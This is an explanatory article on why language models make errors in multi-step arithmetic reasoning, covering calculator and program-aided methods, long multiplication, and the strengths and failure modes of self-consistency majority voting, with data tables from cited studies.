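Real solutions break both simple assumptions. Errors cluster in hard problems, so the average score over a mixed test falls more slowly than pⁿ. A model can also check its earlier work, as reasoning models often do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks every step, retries a rejected step from the last accepted result, and gives up after a fixed number of tries. In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the task succeeds more than 95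 percent of the time. Without checks, and with each step 95 percent likely to be correct, it would succeed about 0.6 percent of the time.

The example depends on a very good check. Retries make the procedure less likely to give up, but they don't catch wrong results that pass the check. To get all 100 steps right 95 percent of the time, at most about 1 in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong. A model can check a sum by redoing it another way. It is harder to check whether the sum was the right one for the word problem, and most of LaMDA's failures came from sums that weren't.

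### What a calculator repairs

Wei and colleagues tested how much of the error came from calculation. They used a Python program to recompute every equation in each chain of thought and carry the corrected results into later equations by matching the text. The program left the model's wording and choice of operations unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this correction. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, is far smaller than the others.

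| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.4 → 6.9 | 12.5 → 28.3 | 19.1 → 42.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3 → 17.8 | 37.5 → 42.1 | 57.9 → 69.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9 → 49.6 | 68.9 → 70.3 | 87.1 → 87.5 |
| Codex | 63.1 → 65.4 | 76.4 → 77.0 | 92.6 → 93.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9 → 58.6 | 79.0 → 79.8 | 93.3 → 93.5 |

The calculator more than doubled UL2's scores on the two easier sets but barely changed those of the strongest models. PaLM 540B and GPT-3 evidently did most of these small calculations correctly already, and their wrong answers usually came from setting up the wrong calculation.

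The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the strength of the model. On GSM8K, the calculator fixed only 3 to 6 percent of the failures of every model in the table, including UL2. SVAMP problems need at most two operations, so even a weak model often sets them up correctly and then makes an arithmetic error. A weak model rarely sets up the longer GSM8K problems correctly, and a calculator can't fix a wrong set-up.

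The sample of 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA suggests a gain of nearly 7 points, or 8 percent of its failures, but the actual gain was 3.5 points. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference. The correction program was also crude. Chen and colleagues, who used the same technique, blame its rigid processing for missing errors that it should have caught. On ASDiv, another set of school problems, the program lowered PaLM 540B's score from 73.9 to 72.6 percent.

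### Letting a computer run the whole calculation

In late 2022 two teams independently moved all the arithmetic out of the model. The model writes a short program as its chain of thought, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs the program and returns the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, call this a program-aided language model, and Chen and colleagues call it program-of-thoughts prompting. In this style, Dan's rose bushes would become:

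```
bushes = 3
roses_per_bush = 25
thorns_per_rose = 8
answer = bushes * roses_per_bush * thorns_per_rose
```

The model never has to produce the number 600. It only has to name the quantities and say how they combine.

Gao and colleagues found that Codex scored 65.6 percent on GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought and 72.0 percent with programs. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it is a weak test of arithmetic. They built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, the ordinary chain of thought fell to 23.1 percent (their text gives 20.1), while programs still scored 61.2 percent.

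In 16 of 25 questions compared, the model's reasoning in words was nearly identical for the original and large-number versions, so arithmetic was the main cause of the errors. It was not the only cause, because the model's score still fell by 11 points with the large numbers when it wrote Python programs to do the calculations. Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so that drop must come from faults in the programs or in the altered questions.

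The interpreter is essential. When Gao and colleagues had Codex both write the program and work out its result, it scored 23.2 percent on GSM8K, not far above the 19.7 percent for standard prompting. Variable names matter too. With meaningless names such as "a" and "b", accuracy fell to 59.0 percent, below that of an ordinary chain of thought. Apparently a name like "roses_per_bush" helps the model keep track of what each number stands for.

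Chen and colleagues compared a calculator with program writing under the same conditions. On GSM8K, Codex scored 63.1 percent with a chain of thought, 65.4 percent with a calculator added and 71.6 percent with programs. If programs removed only calculation errors, the calculator's score should have been closer to the programs' score. Some of the difference is due to the calculator being crude, but writing a program probably also makes the model set up the problem more carefully. The program has to be in steps, though. When Codex had to put everything into one equation for the computer to solve, it scored 45.8 percent.

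Voting over many sampled solutions removes some of the same slips. With 40 samples, programs' lead over text in Gao and colleagues' tests shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. Programs also helped GPT-4, a stronger model released in 2023. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its score rose from 92.0 to 97.2 percent on GSM8K, which is close to the highest score the test can measure because some of its problems are faulty. On FinQA, a set of questions about company accounts whose figures often run to millions, its score rose from 58.2 to 74.0 percent.

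Some errors remain even when a computer does the sums. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that Codex's programs gave on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports. In 47 percent, the program had the right logic but took a wrong value from the report. In 33 percent the logic was wrong, and in 15 percent both the value and the logic were wrong. They judged the remaining 5 percent to be correct. These two kinds of error correspond to the wrong numbers and wrong set-ups in LaMDA's solutions. An interpreter can't detect either kind, and it will also run a program that uses an irrelevant number from the question.

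### Planning and execution

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, separate planning from execution more systematically. Planning means extracting the quantities from the question and defining how they relate, and execution means carrying out the plan and keeping track of the results. In one of their examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20 percent. Planning here means seeing that the true number is 48 ÷ 1.2, not 48 × 0.8, and execution means calculating that this is 40.

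They compared five ways of answering on GSM8K, on GSM-Hard and on two sets of logic puzzles:

- The model answers directly.
- The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
- The model writes a plan, in the form of a program, and then states the answer at once.
- The model writes the same sort of plan and works through it step by step.
- The model writes a plan and a computer runs it.

In many cases, models got only a small part of the gain when they wrote a plan and then answered immediately. They needed to work through the steps, which made the most difference on the mathematical datasets. Running the plan on a computer beat both step-by-step methods in most settings. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps mainly with execution and is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a program that carries out the steps exactly.

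Their wider survey supports the first half of that conclusion. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on mathematics and 14.2 on other tasks with symbols, but by less than one point on tasks outside mathematics, symbols and logic. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95 percent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

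This is compatible with LaMDA's wrong solutions, where planning was the larger problem. Sprague and colleagues measured what a model gains by writing out its steps, whereas Wei and colleagues looked at the errors that remained afterwards. A chain of thought can help mostly with execution and still leave a weak model with mostly planning errors, because it doesn't teach the model to understand the story. The models of 2024 also planned school problems far better than LaMDA did, so a larger share of their remaining errors were in execution.

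### Long multiplication

A bare multiplication such as 347 × 826 tests mainly execution, since there is no word problem to misread. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products, each with a possible carry, and an addition of three rows: 2,082 + 6,940 + 277,600 = 286,622. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n small operations, but multiplying them this way takes about n². Long multiplication is therefore harder than addition for a model that has to calculate without external tools.

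In 2023 the best models were poor at multi-digit multiplication. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit problems and ChatGPT 55 percent, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, once with only the answers and once with the steps written out. Both versions did almost perfectly on problem sizes from the training set and failed on larger ones.

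Dziri and colleagues compared each intermediate value in the written calculations with the correct one. A local error is a wrong operation on correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct operation on an input that was already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, as one would expect if one mistake makes the later steps wrong. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were absent from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct answers came after at least one error in the steps.

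Partly correct answers can be misleading too. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (7 × 6 = 42, so 347 × 826 ends in 2), and the first digit follows roughly from their first digits. Models learned both shortcuts, so a wrong product can begin and end with the correct digits.

Newer models do far better, even without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications when they must answer immediately. Frontier models still could not do five-digit multiplication this way in July 2026. The limit has moved by a digit or two since 2023, which fits the theory that a network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass.

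The number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Close enough?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and found that accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. Carries in multiplication can exceed 9. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so 17 carries over. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits predicts accuracy well. This product is 6 × 6 = 36 for 347 × 826 and 6 × 2 = 12 for 300 × 800.

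Reasoning models do much better on long multiplications, but only when they can write a large number of reasoning tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave frontier models numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. They scored each answer by how many of 15 significant digits were right before the first error. On multiplication, no model without reasoning scored above 60 percent, or about nine digits. Addition was nearly perfect for almost every model, with or without long reasoning.

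Kreitner and colleagues treat the scores of closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as upper bounds, because they could not rule out that these models used a calculator without showing it. A single calculation also took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens, though a one-line program can do the same calculation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) breaks accuracy down by the number of digits. Frontier models stayed above 50 percent through eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at 15. These results are hard to compare with those of Kreitner and colleagues, who mixed numbers of all lengths up to 15 digits and whose scores depended heavily on how much reasoning a model could write.

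Liu and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. They gave the models 50 problems for each combination of length and operation, with 32 attempts at each problem. Similar first-attempt accuracy could go with very different shares of problems solved at least once over repeated attempts, so a first-attempt score doesn't show how many errors would disappear on another try. A majority vote can't help on a problem that a model gets wrong every time, because the right answer is not among its attempts.

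## How does self-consistency work, and how much did it add?

A model that gets a problem wrong once will often get it right on another try. Self-consistency uses those other tries without anyone knowing in advance which of them are right. In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. They put the question after the eight worked exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.
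2. They drew 40 sampled solutions from the model, each independent of the others. The temperature was 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for PaLM and OpenAI's models. For the Google models, they also limited each draw to the 40 most probable tokens.
3. A program took the first number after "The answer is" in each solution.
4. The program counted how often each number occurred and returned the most frequent one. In a tie, it returned whichever of the tied answers had come up first.

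If the sampled solutions end in the answers a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, the returned answer is

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a).

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if solution i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. "Arg max" picks the a with the most votes.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. LaMDA's greedy solution multiplied the 7 eggs she uses by $2 and answered 14. Five sampled solutions ended in 26, 18, 14, 18 and 18, so the vote returned the correct answer, 18. The solution ending in 26 had the right set-up, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but calculated the bracket as 13 instead of 9. The one ending in 14 repeated the greedy solution's mistake. Because the two mistakes led to different numbers, each wrong answer got only one vote.

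### Adding up the different routes

In another of their problems, Henry bikes 60 miles, stopping after the first 20 and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find how far he rode between the stops. PaLM 540B's greedy solution was 60 − 20 = 40, which leaves out the last 15 miles. One sampled solution was 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another put the second stop at 60 − 15 = 45 miles and then subtracted the first 20, which also gives 25. The greedy solution's arithmetic was correct, so a calculator could not have fixed it.

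Greedy decoding builds, roughly, the single most probable text. The user wants the most probable answer, which may be a different one, as Zhou (2024), in *LLM Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides by a co-author of the method, points out. Many different texts can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that end in it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning, answer | question), summed over every possible chain of reasoning.

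Marginalising over the reasoning means adding up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer, whatever steps they take. Nobody can list every possible solution, but sampling approximates the sum. The model generates each solution in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples ending in 25 estimates the total probability of 25.

As an invented example, suppose a model reaches the correct answer to the bike problem, 25, with a probability of 40 percent, and each of six wrong answers with 10 percent. The solutions ending in 25 take many forms, each with a small probability, so the most probable single text could still end in a wrong answer such as 40. One sampled solution would be right 40 percent of the time, a vote over five samples about 60 percent, and a vote over 40 samples about 99 percent. The correct answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not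 a majority.

The calculation assumes that wrong answers are scattered. If most samples shared one wrong answer, extra samples would make the vote more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the same intuition that a hard problem often has several valid routes to the right answer, while faulty routes tend to end in random errors. Only tests can show how often this assumption holds.

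The formula also shows why voting is useful with chains of thought. If a model answered immediately with a single token, there would be no reasoning to sum over, so greedy decoding would already return the most probable answer and a vote could at best return the same one.

### The gains of 2022

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding and with a vote over 40 samples, using the same chain-of-thought prompt. The last column shows how much the number of wrong answers on GSM8K fell.

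| Model | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K | Fall in wrong GSM8K answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 10.7 → 14.7 | 12.6 → 19.4 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 3% |
| LaMDA 137B | 51.8 → 75.7 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 17.1 → 27.7 | 13% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.7 → 99.3 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 41% |
| Codex | 96.2 → 100.0 | 75.8 → 86.8 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 45% |

Some starting scores differ from those Wei and colleagues reported for the same exemplars. LaMDA, for instance, starts at 17.1 percent here but at 14.3 percent in their paper. It is therefore safest to calculate each gain from scores in the same row.

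Self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM and Codex on GSM8K by 17.9 points each, removing more than two fifths of their wrong answers. The calculator that Wei and colleagues added had removed only 3 to 6 percent of any model's failures on the same test. Unless the calculator missed many arithmetic slips, most of the errors that voting repaired must have been in the set-up of the problem, like the missing 15 miles in the bike trip. Wang and colleagues give another example of a set-up error, in which a book costs $19.50 after a 25 percent discount. PaLM's greedy solution took 75 percent of $19.50 to find the original price, while two sampled solutions correctly divided by 0.75 and got $26. Voting can also fix calculation errors. LaMDA's greedy solution gave 10 + 36 − 3 as 41, while two sampled solutions to the same problem reached the correct 43.

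Wang and colleagues picked these examples to show successes. The scores in the table are net figures, because a vote can also replace a correct greedy answer with a wrong one.

UL2 gained the fewest points on SVAMP and GSM8K. On MultiArith only Codex gained less, and it had reached 100 percent. A model that solves 4 percent of GSM8K probably writes the right answer to most of the other problems rarely or never, so voting can seldom select it. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that some abilities, such as arithmetic, appear only once a model is large enough. Relative to its starting score, UL2 improved the most, with 78 percent more correct answers on GSM8K, compared with 30 percent more for Codex. But the last column matters more for a defence against errors, and there voting barely helped UL2.

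Voting can even make very small models less accurate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested models with about half a billion and one billion parameters on GSM8K and on harder mathematics problems. Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 percent of prompts. In one combination of model and test, it scored 3 points below greedy decoding.

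### Which part of the method does the work?

Self-consistency gives the model several attempts, samples them at random, and picks the most common answer instead of using the model's probabilities to select one text. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods that share some of these features.

Beam search uses extra computation to look for a more probable text. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, called beams, extends them token by token, and returns the most probable complete text. With one beam, it is the same as greedy decoding. The table gives UL2's accuracy in percent for equal numbers of beams and sampled solutions.

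| Test and method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, most probable beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| AQuA, vote over the beams | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| AQuA, vote over sampled solutions | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| MultiArith, most probable beam | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| MultiArith, vote over the beams | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
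| MultiArith, vote over sampled solutions | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

Widening the beam, which finds more probable texts, did not improve UL2's accuracy on MultiArith and lowered it on AQuA, where 40 beams scored about half of what random guessing would. Voting over the beams recovered most of the loss on AQuA but still did worse than voting over sampled solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since beam search tends to produce similar texts that repeat the same mistakes. UL2 is a weak model for this test (its AQuA scores are all close to guessing), so the trend across each row is more informative than any single difference.

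Sample-and-rank draws the same random solutions as self-consistency but returns the one the model gave the highest probability per token. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on an OpenAI model, code-davinci-001, with up to 40 samples. Self-consistency raised the model's score by 8.8 points on GSM8K and 23.2 on MultiArith, while sample-and-rank raised both scores by much less. Both methods had the same solutions to choose from, so the difference comes entirely from choosing the most common answer instead of the highest-ranked solution.

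Later work suggests why choosing the single highest-scoring solution does worse than voting. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) examines a score called stable rank, which measures how varied the network's internal values are over a response. Wrong but elaborate responses can score highly, and the more responses are sampled, the more likely it is that one of them will have an extreme score and be chosen. In a vote, such a response adds only one vote for its answer. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that grouping solutions by their final answer never gives a larger modelling error than scoring each solution by its own probability, and gives a smaller one whenever it combines different correct solutions.

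Another possibility is that any kind of variation would work. Researchers already knew that the order and choice of exemplars affect a model's answers, so Wang and colleagues varied the prompt instead of the sampling. They ran greedy decoding on each version and took a vote over the results. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 17.1 | 51.8 | 38.9 |
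| Vote over 3 sets of exemplars | 18.6 | 57.1 | 42.1 |
| Vote over 40 orders of the same exemplars | 19.2 | 60.9 | 42.7 |
| Vote over 40 sampled solutions | 27.7 | 75.7 | 53.3 |

On GSM8K, combining answers from 40 exemplar orders gave a fifth of the gain from combining 40 sampled answers. The results for PaLM were similar. It scored 59.6 percent with 40 orders and 58.9 percent with 40 different sets of exemplars, against 74.4 percent with self-consistency. PaLM scored 75.4 percent when self-consistency also used varied exemplars and 73.8 percent when it used varied orders, so varying the prompt adds almost nothing once the samples are random.

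Wang and colleagues also took votes across different models, using one greedy solution from each, and got worse results than from the best model alone. PaLM and LaMDA together scored 36.9 percent on GSM8K, while PaLM alone scored 56.5 percent. This is weak evidence about voting, because when two voters disagree, the vote is a tie and the tie-break picks one of them. The result should therefore be close to the average of the two models' scores, which is 36.8 percent.

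### Should some votes count for more?

Wang and colleagues tried weighting the votes on PaLM by the probability the model computed for each solution, instead of giving every solution one vote. With the probability of the whole solution as the weight, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9 percent, only a little above greedy decoding. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, a solution that is 20 tokens shorter than another gets about eight times the weight. A few short solutions can therefore outweigh all the others.

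Correcting for length brought the weighted vote to 74.1 percent, about the same as the 74.4 percent for a plain count. PaLM's corrected probabilities for its different solutions were similar, so weighting the votes hardly changed the result. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't reliably separate correct solutions from wrong ones. This would also explain why Cobbe and colleagues had to train a verifier.

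Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared plain majority voting with seven ways of weighting votes by some measure of confidence, on eight recent open models and five tests. After a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations improved on plain voting. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases, not much better than chance.

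### From 1 sample to 40

A single sampled solution is usually worse than the greedy one, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely wrong step. In UL2's first column above, a single sample scored 19.7 percent on AQuA against 23.6 for greedy decoding, and 9.5 against 10.7 on MultiArith. With five samples, the vote beat greedy decoding on both tests.

LaMDA's accuracy rose quickly with the first few samples and then more slowly. On GSM8K it scored 17.1 percent with greedy decoding, 21.1 with 5 samples, 24.3 with 10 and 27.7 with 40. On MultiArith it scored 51.8, 62.7, 70.5 and 75.7 percent. The gains slow because the vote shares settle towards the model's actual probabilities. Once the most probable answer reliably wins the vote, more samples rarely change the result, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct.

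Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples to get most of the gain with less computation. Their results support 10 better than 5, because LaMDA got 68 percent of its full gain on GSM8K and 78 percent on MultiArith with ten samples, but 38 and 46 percent with five. Each extra sample takes the computation needed to generate another complete solution.

The sampling settings made less difference. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of candidate tokens in each draw, and voting beat greedy decoding at every setting they tried. Voting worked better at temperatures high enough to make the solutions differ, such as 0.5 or 0.7.

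### Faulty exemplars, and no exemplars at all

People make mistakes when they write exemplars, so Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reasoning steps. They replaced every number in the chains of thought with a random one, except the final answers. For example, an exemplar that had correctly added 3 and 2 cars to get 5 now read 7 + 6 = 5. With greedy decoding, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent. That drop is small for a prompt with so many wrong sums, and it fits the finding by Kojima and colleagues that models learn the answer format from exemplars more than the task.

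With the same faulty exemplars, voting over 10, 20 and 40 samples scored 20.0, 21.7 and 23.4 percent. This beat greedy decoding with correct exemplars, but voting over 40 samples with correct exemplars scored higher still, at 27.7 percent. The faulty steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points without voting and by 4.3 points with a 40-sample vote.

Wang and colleagues tested PaLM on GSM8K with three sets of exemplars they wrote by hand. The model scored 56.5, 54.6 and 54.0 percent with greedy decoding and 74.4, 72.1 and 70.4 percent with voting, a gain of at least 16 points for each set. The gap between the best and worst sets grew from 2.5 to 4 points, so voting did not make the choice of exemplars matter less.

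Self-consistency produced its largest gain on GSM8K without any exemplars. With only the instruction "Let's think step by step", PaLM scored 43.0 percent with greedy decoding and 69.2 percent with a vote over 40 samples. Voting narrowed the gap between this instruction and the eight exemplars from 13.5 points to 5.2. A user without worked examples could therefore make up much of the difference by sampling 40 solutions instead of generating one.

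Voting helped little when the chain of thought was very short. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the exemplars to contain only equations, LaMDA scored 5.0 percent with greedy decoding and 6.5 percent with voting over 40 samples. They reason that a short equation leaves little room for the model to vary its reasoning. The low starting score probably matters too, as it did for UL2.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

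Voting also gives the share of samples that agree with the winning answer, which greedy decoding doesn't provide. In the example with Janet's eggs, it was three out of five. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. Low agreement would be a sign that the answer may be wrong, so a system could pass those problems to a person or to a stronger model.

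Later tests support a weaker version of this claim. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that 80 percent agreement shows a strong preference for an answer, not an 80 percent chance that it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated positively with a correct vote in all twelve comparisons, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Those questions are much harder than GSM8K, so the signal may be more useful on school arithmetic.

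### Answers must be comparable

Self-consistency requires a program that can tell whether two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues define the method for questions whose correct answer comes from a fixed set. School word problems suit it well because each has one number as its answer, although the program still has to count "$18" and "18" as votes for the same answer.

Careless matching can distort the count even on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. The number fell to four after he removed the responses his grading program could not match to an option.

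Exact matching fails on open questions. Zhou gives the example of a question about where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One response names Japan, China and the United Kingdom, another names Japan, China and India, and a third gives a longer list. No two lists are identical, so each response would get a single vote. Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed a variant in 2023, universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the responses and picks the one most consistent with the rest. In the coffee example, that is the second response, whose countries also appear in the other lists.

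## When does majority voting return the wrong answer?

A majority vote returns the wrong answer when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. With enough samples, the model's most probable answer wins the vote. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves this for models with a finite number of possible answers and a single most probable one.

How quickly this happens depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. According to a proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote over K samples returns the most probable of m possible answers with a probability of at least

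1 − (m − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

The proof compares the most probable answer with one rival at a time. Each sample adds one vote to the most probable answer's lead, takes one away or leaves it unchanged, and the average change is at least γ. The chance that the lead has vanished after K samples therefore shrinks exponentially with K. Adding up these chances over all m − 1 rivals gives the bound, which holds whether the most probable answer is right or wrong.

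The accuracy of a single sample therefore doesn't determine whether the vote is right. If a model solves a problem only 30 percent of the time but spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10 percent each, a vote over 40 samples is right about 92 percent of the time.

Suppose a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. A majority vote over 41 samples is right only about 10 percent of the time, and adding more samples brings that close to zero. The question itself can cause such a shared error, as when a distractor in a GSM-IC problem misleads many samples in the same way.

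If a question has only two possible answers, all wrong samples give the same answer, so voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time. Condorcet published this result, the jury theorem, in 1785. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are, which happens 68 percent of the time. With 41 samples, the vote is right about 90 percent of the time. A model that is right only 52 percent of the time needs about 1,700 samples for the vote to be right 95 percent of the time.

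### An invented test of 100 problems

A real test mixes problems of all these kinds. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column assumes a very large number of samples.

| Problems | One sample is right | Wrong answers | Solved with one sample | Solved with a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% of the time | Any pattern | 48 | 60 |
| 20 | 40% of the time | Scattered | 8 | 20 |
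| 20 | 25% of the time | One wrong answer at 60% | 5 | 0 |
| All 100 | 61% of the time | | 61 | 80 |

Voting raises the overall score by 19 points, but on the 20 problems with a shared error it removes all the correct answers that a single sample would sometimes have found. Even a vote over five samples solves only between three and four of these problems on average, compared with five for a single sample.

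Average accuracy can also rise and then fall as samples are added. For example, if a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 50 yes-or-no questions correctly and a 45 percent chance on each of another 50, one sample gets 67.5 right on average, a vote over five gets 69.9, a vote over 41 gets about 63, and a very large vote gets 50. Accuracy on the easy questions soon approaches 100 percent, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of self-consistency, but that isn't true in general.

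### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

A common way to describe shared errors is to calculate how many independent votes a set of N correlated votes is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts being right. It is 0 if the attempts succeed independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at ρ = 0.3, which count as about 2.6 independent votes. The effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case, however many attempts there are.

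The samples are independent on each problem but can still have a positive ρ, because ρ averages over problems as well as over pairs of attempts. Across a whole test, two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are harder than others. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives ρ exactly as the variance of the model's accuracy across shared circumstances, here the problems, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy.

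In the invented test of 100 problems, accuracy is 80, 40 or 25 percent depending on the problem, with an average of 61 percent. The variance is 0.056 and p(1 − p) is 0.238, so their ratio, ρ, is about 0.24. Forty samples therefore count as 3.9 effective votes. A large vote still solves 80 problems, because voting succeeds when the right answer gets more votes than any wrong answer. The effective number measures only how tightly the share of right votes clusters around the 61 percent average.

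Aksu proves a matching result for questions with two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the model's accuracy is below one half. If correlation between votes never pushes accuracy that low, it only increases the number of votes needed to reach a given error rate.

Nitarach's estimates of ρ can't show that wrong answers scatter. Nitarach estimated ρ separately for each problem and concluded that they do because all 19 estimates were negative. But for a single problem with N attempts, the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the votes were. That is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.14 for eight.

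In the same study, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 olympiad-level problems by voting over eight attempts with the same prompt. It solved 38 when the eight attempts were split among four prompts with different strategies, and none of the more than 20 variations reliably did better than the original. A smaller model with the same set-up solved 31. Wang and colleagues had also found that varying the prompt added almost nothing once PaLM's answers were sampled at random.

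### Do reasoning models make more shared errors?

Althoubi tested this in September 2026 on two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on four other models. Qwen3 is an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. At each size, both modes use the same network, so differences between them can't come from size or training data. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, the study drew eight samples from each of eight models on each of 1,171 problems, or 74,944 in all.

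To measure how often errors are shared, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. If six of eight samples are wrong, with answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six agreed.

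The table gives the average index with reasoning off and then on. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
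| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all ten results going in that direction would be 1 in 1,024. Althoubi cautions that the comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sizes of one model, and that the uncertainty range includes zero in four of them.

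Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so fewer problems, and probably harder ones, have enough wrong answers to measure. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, but in the other nine the index still rose, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before.

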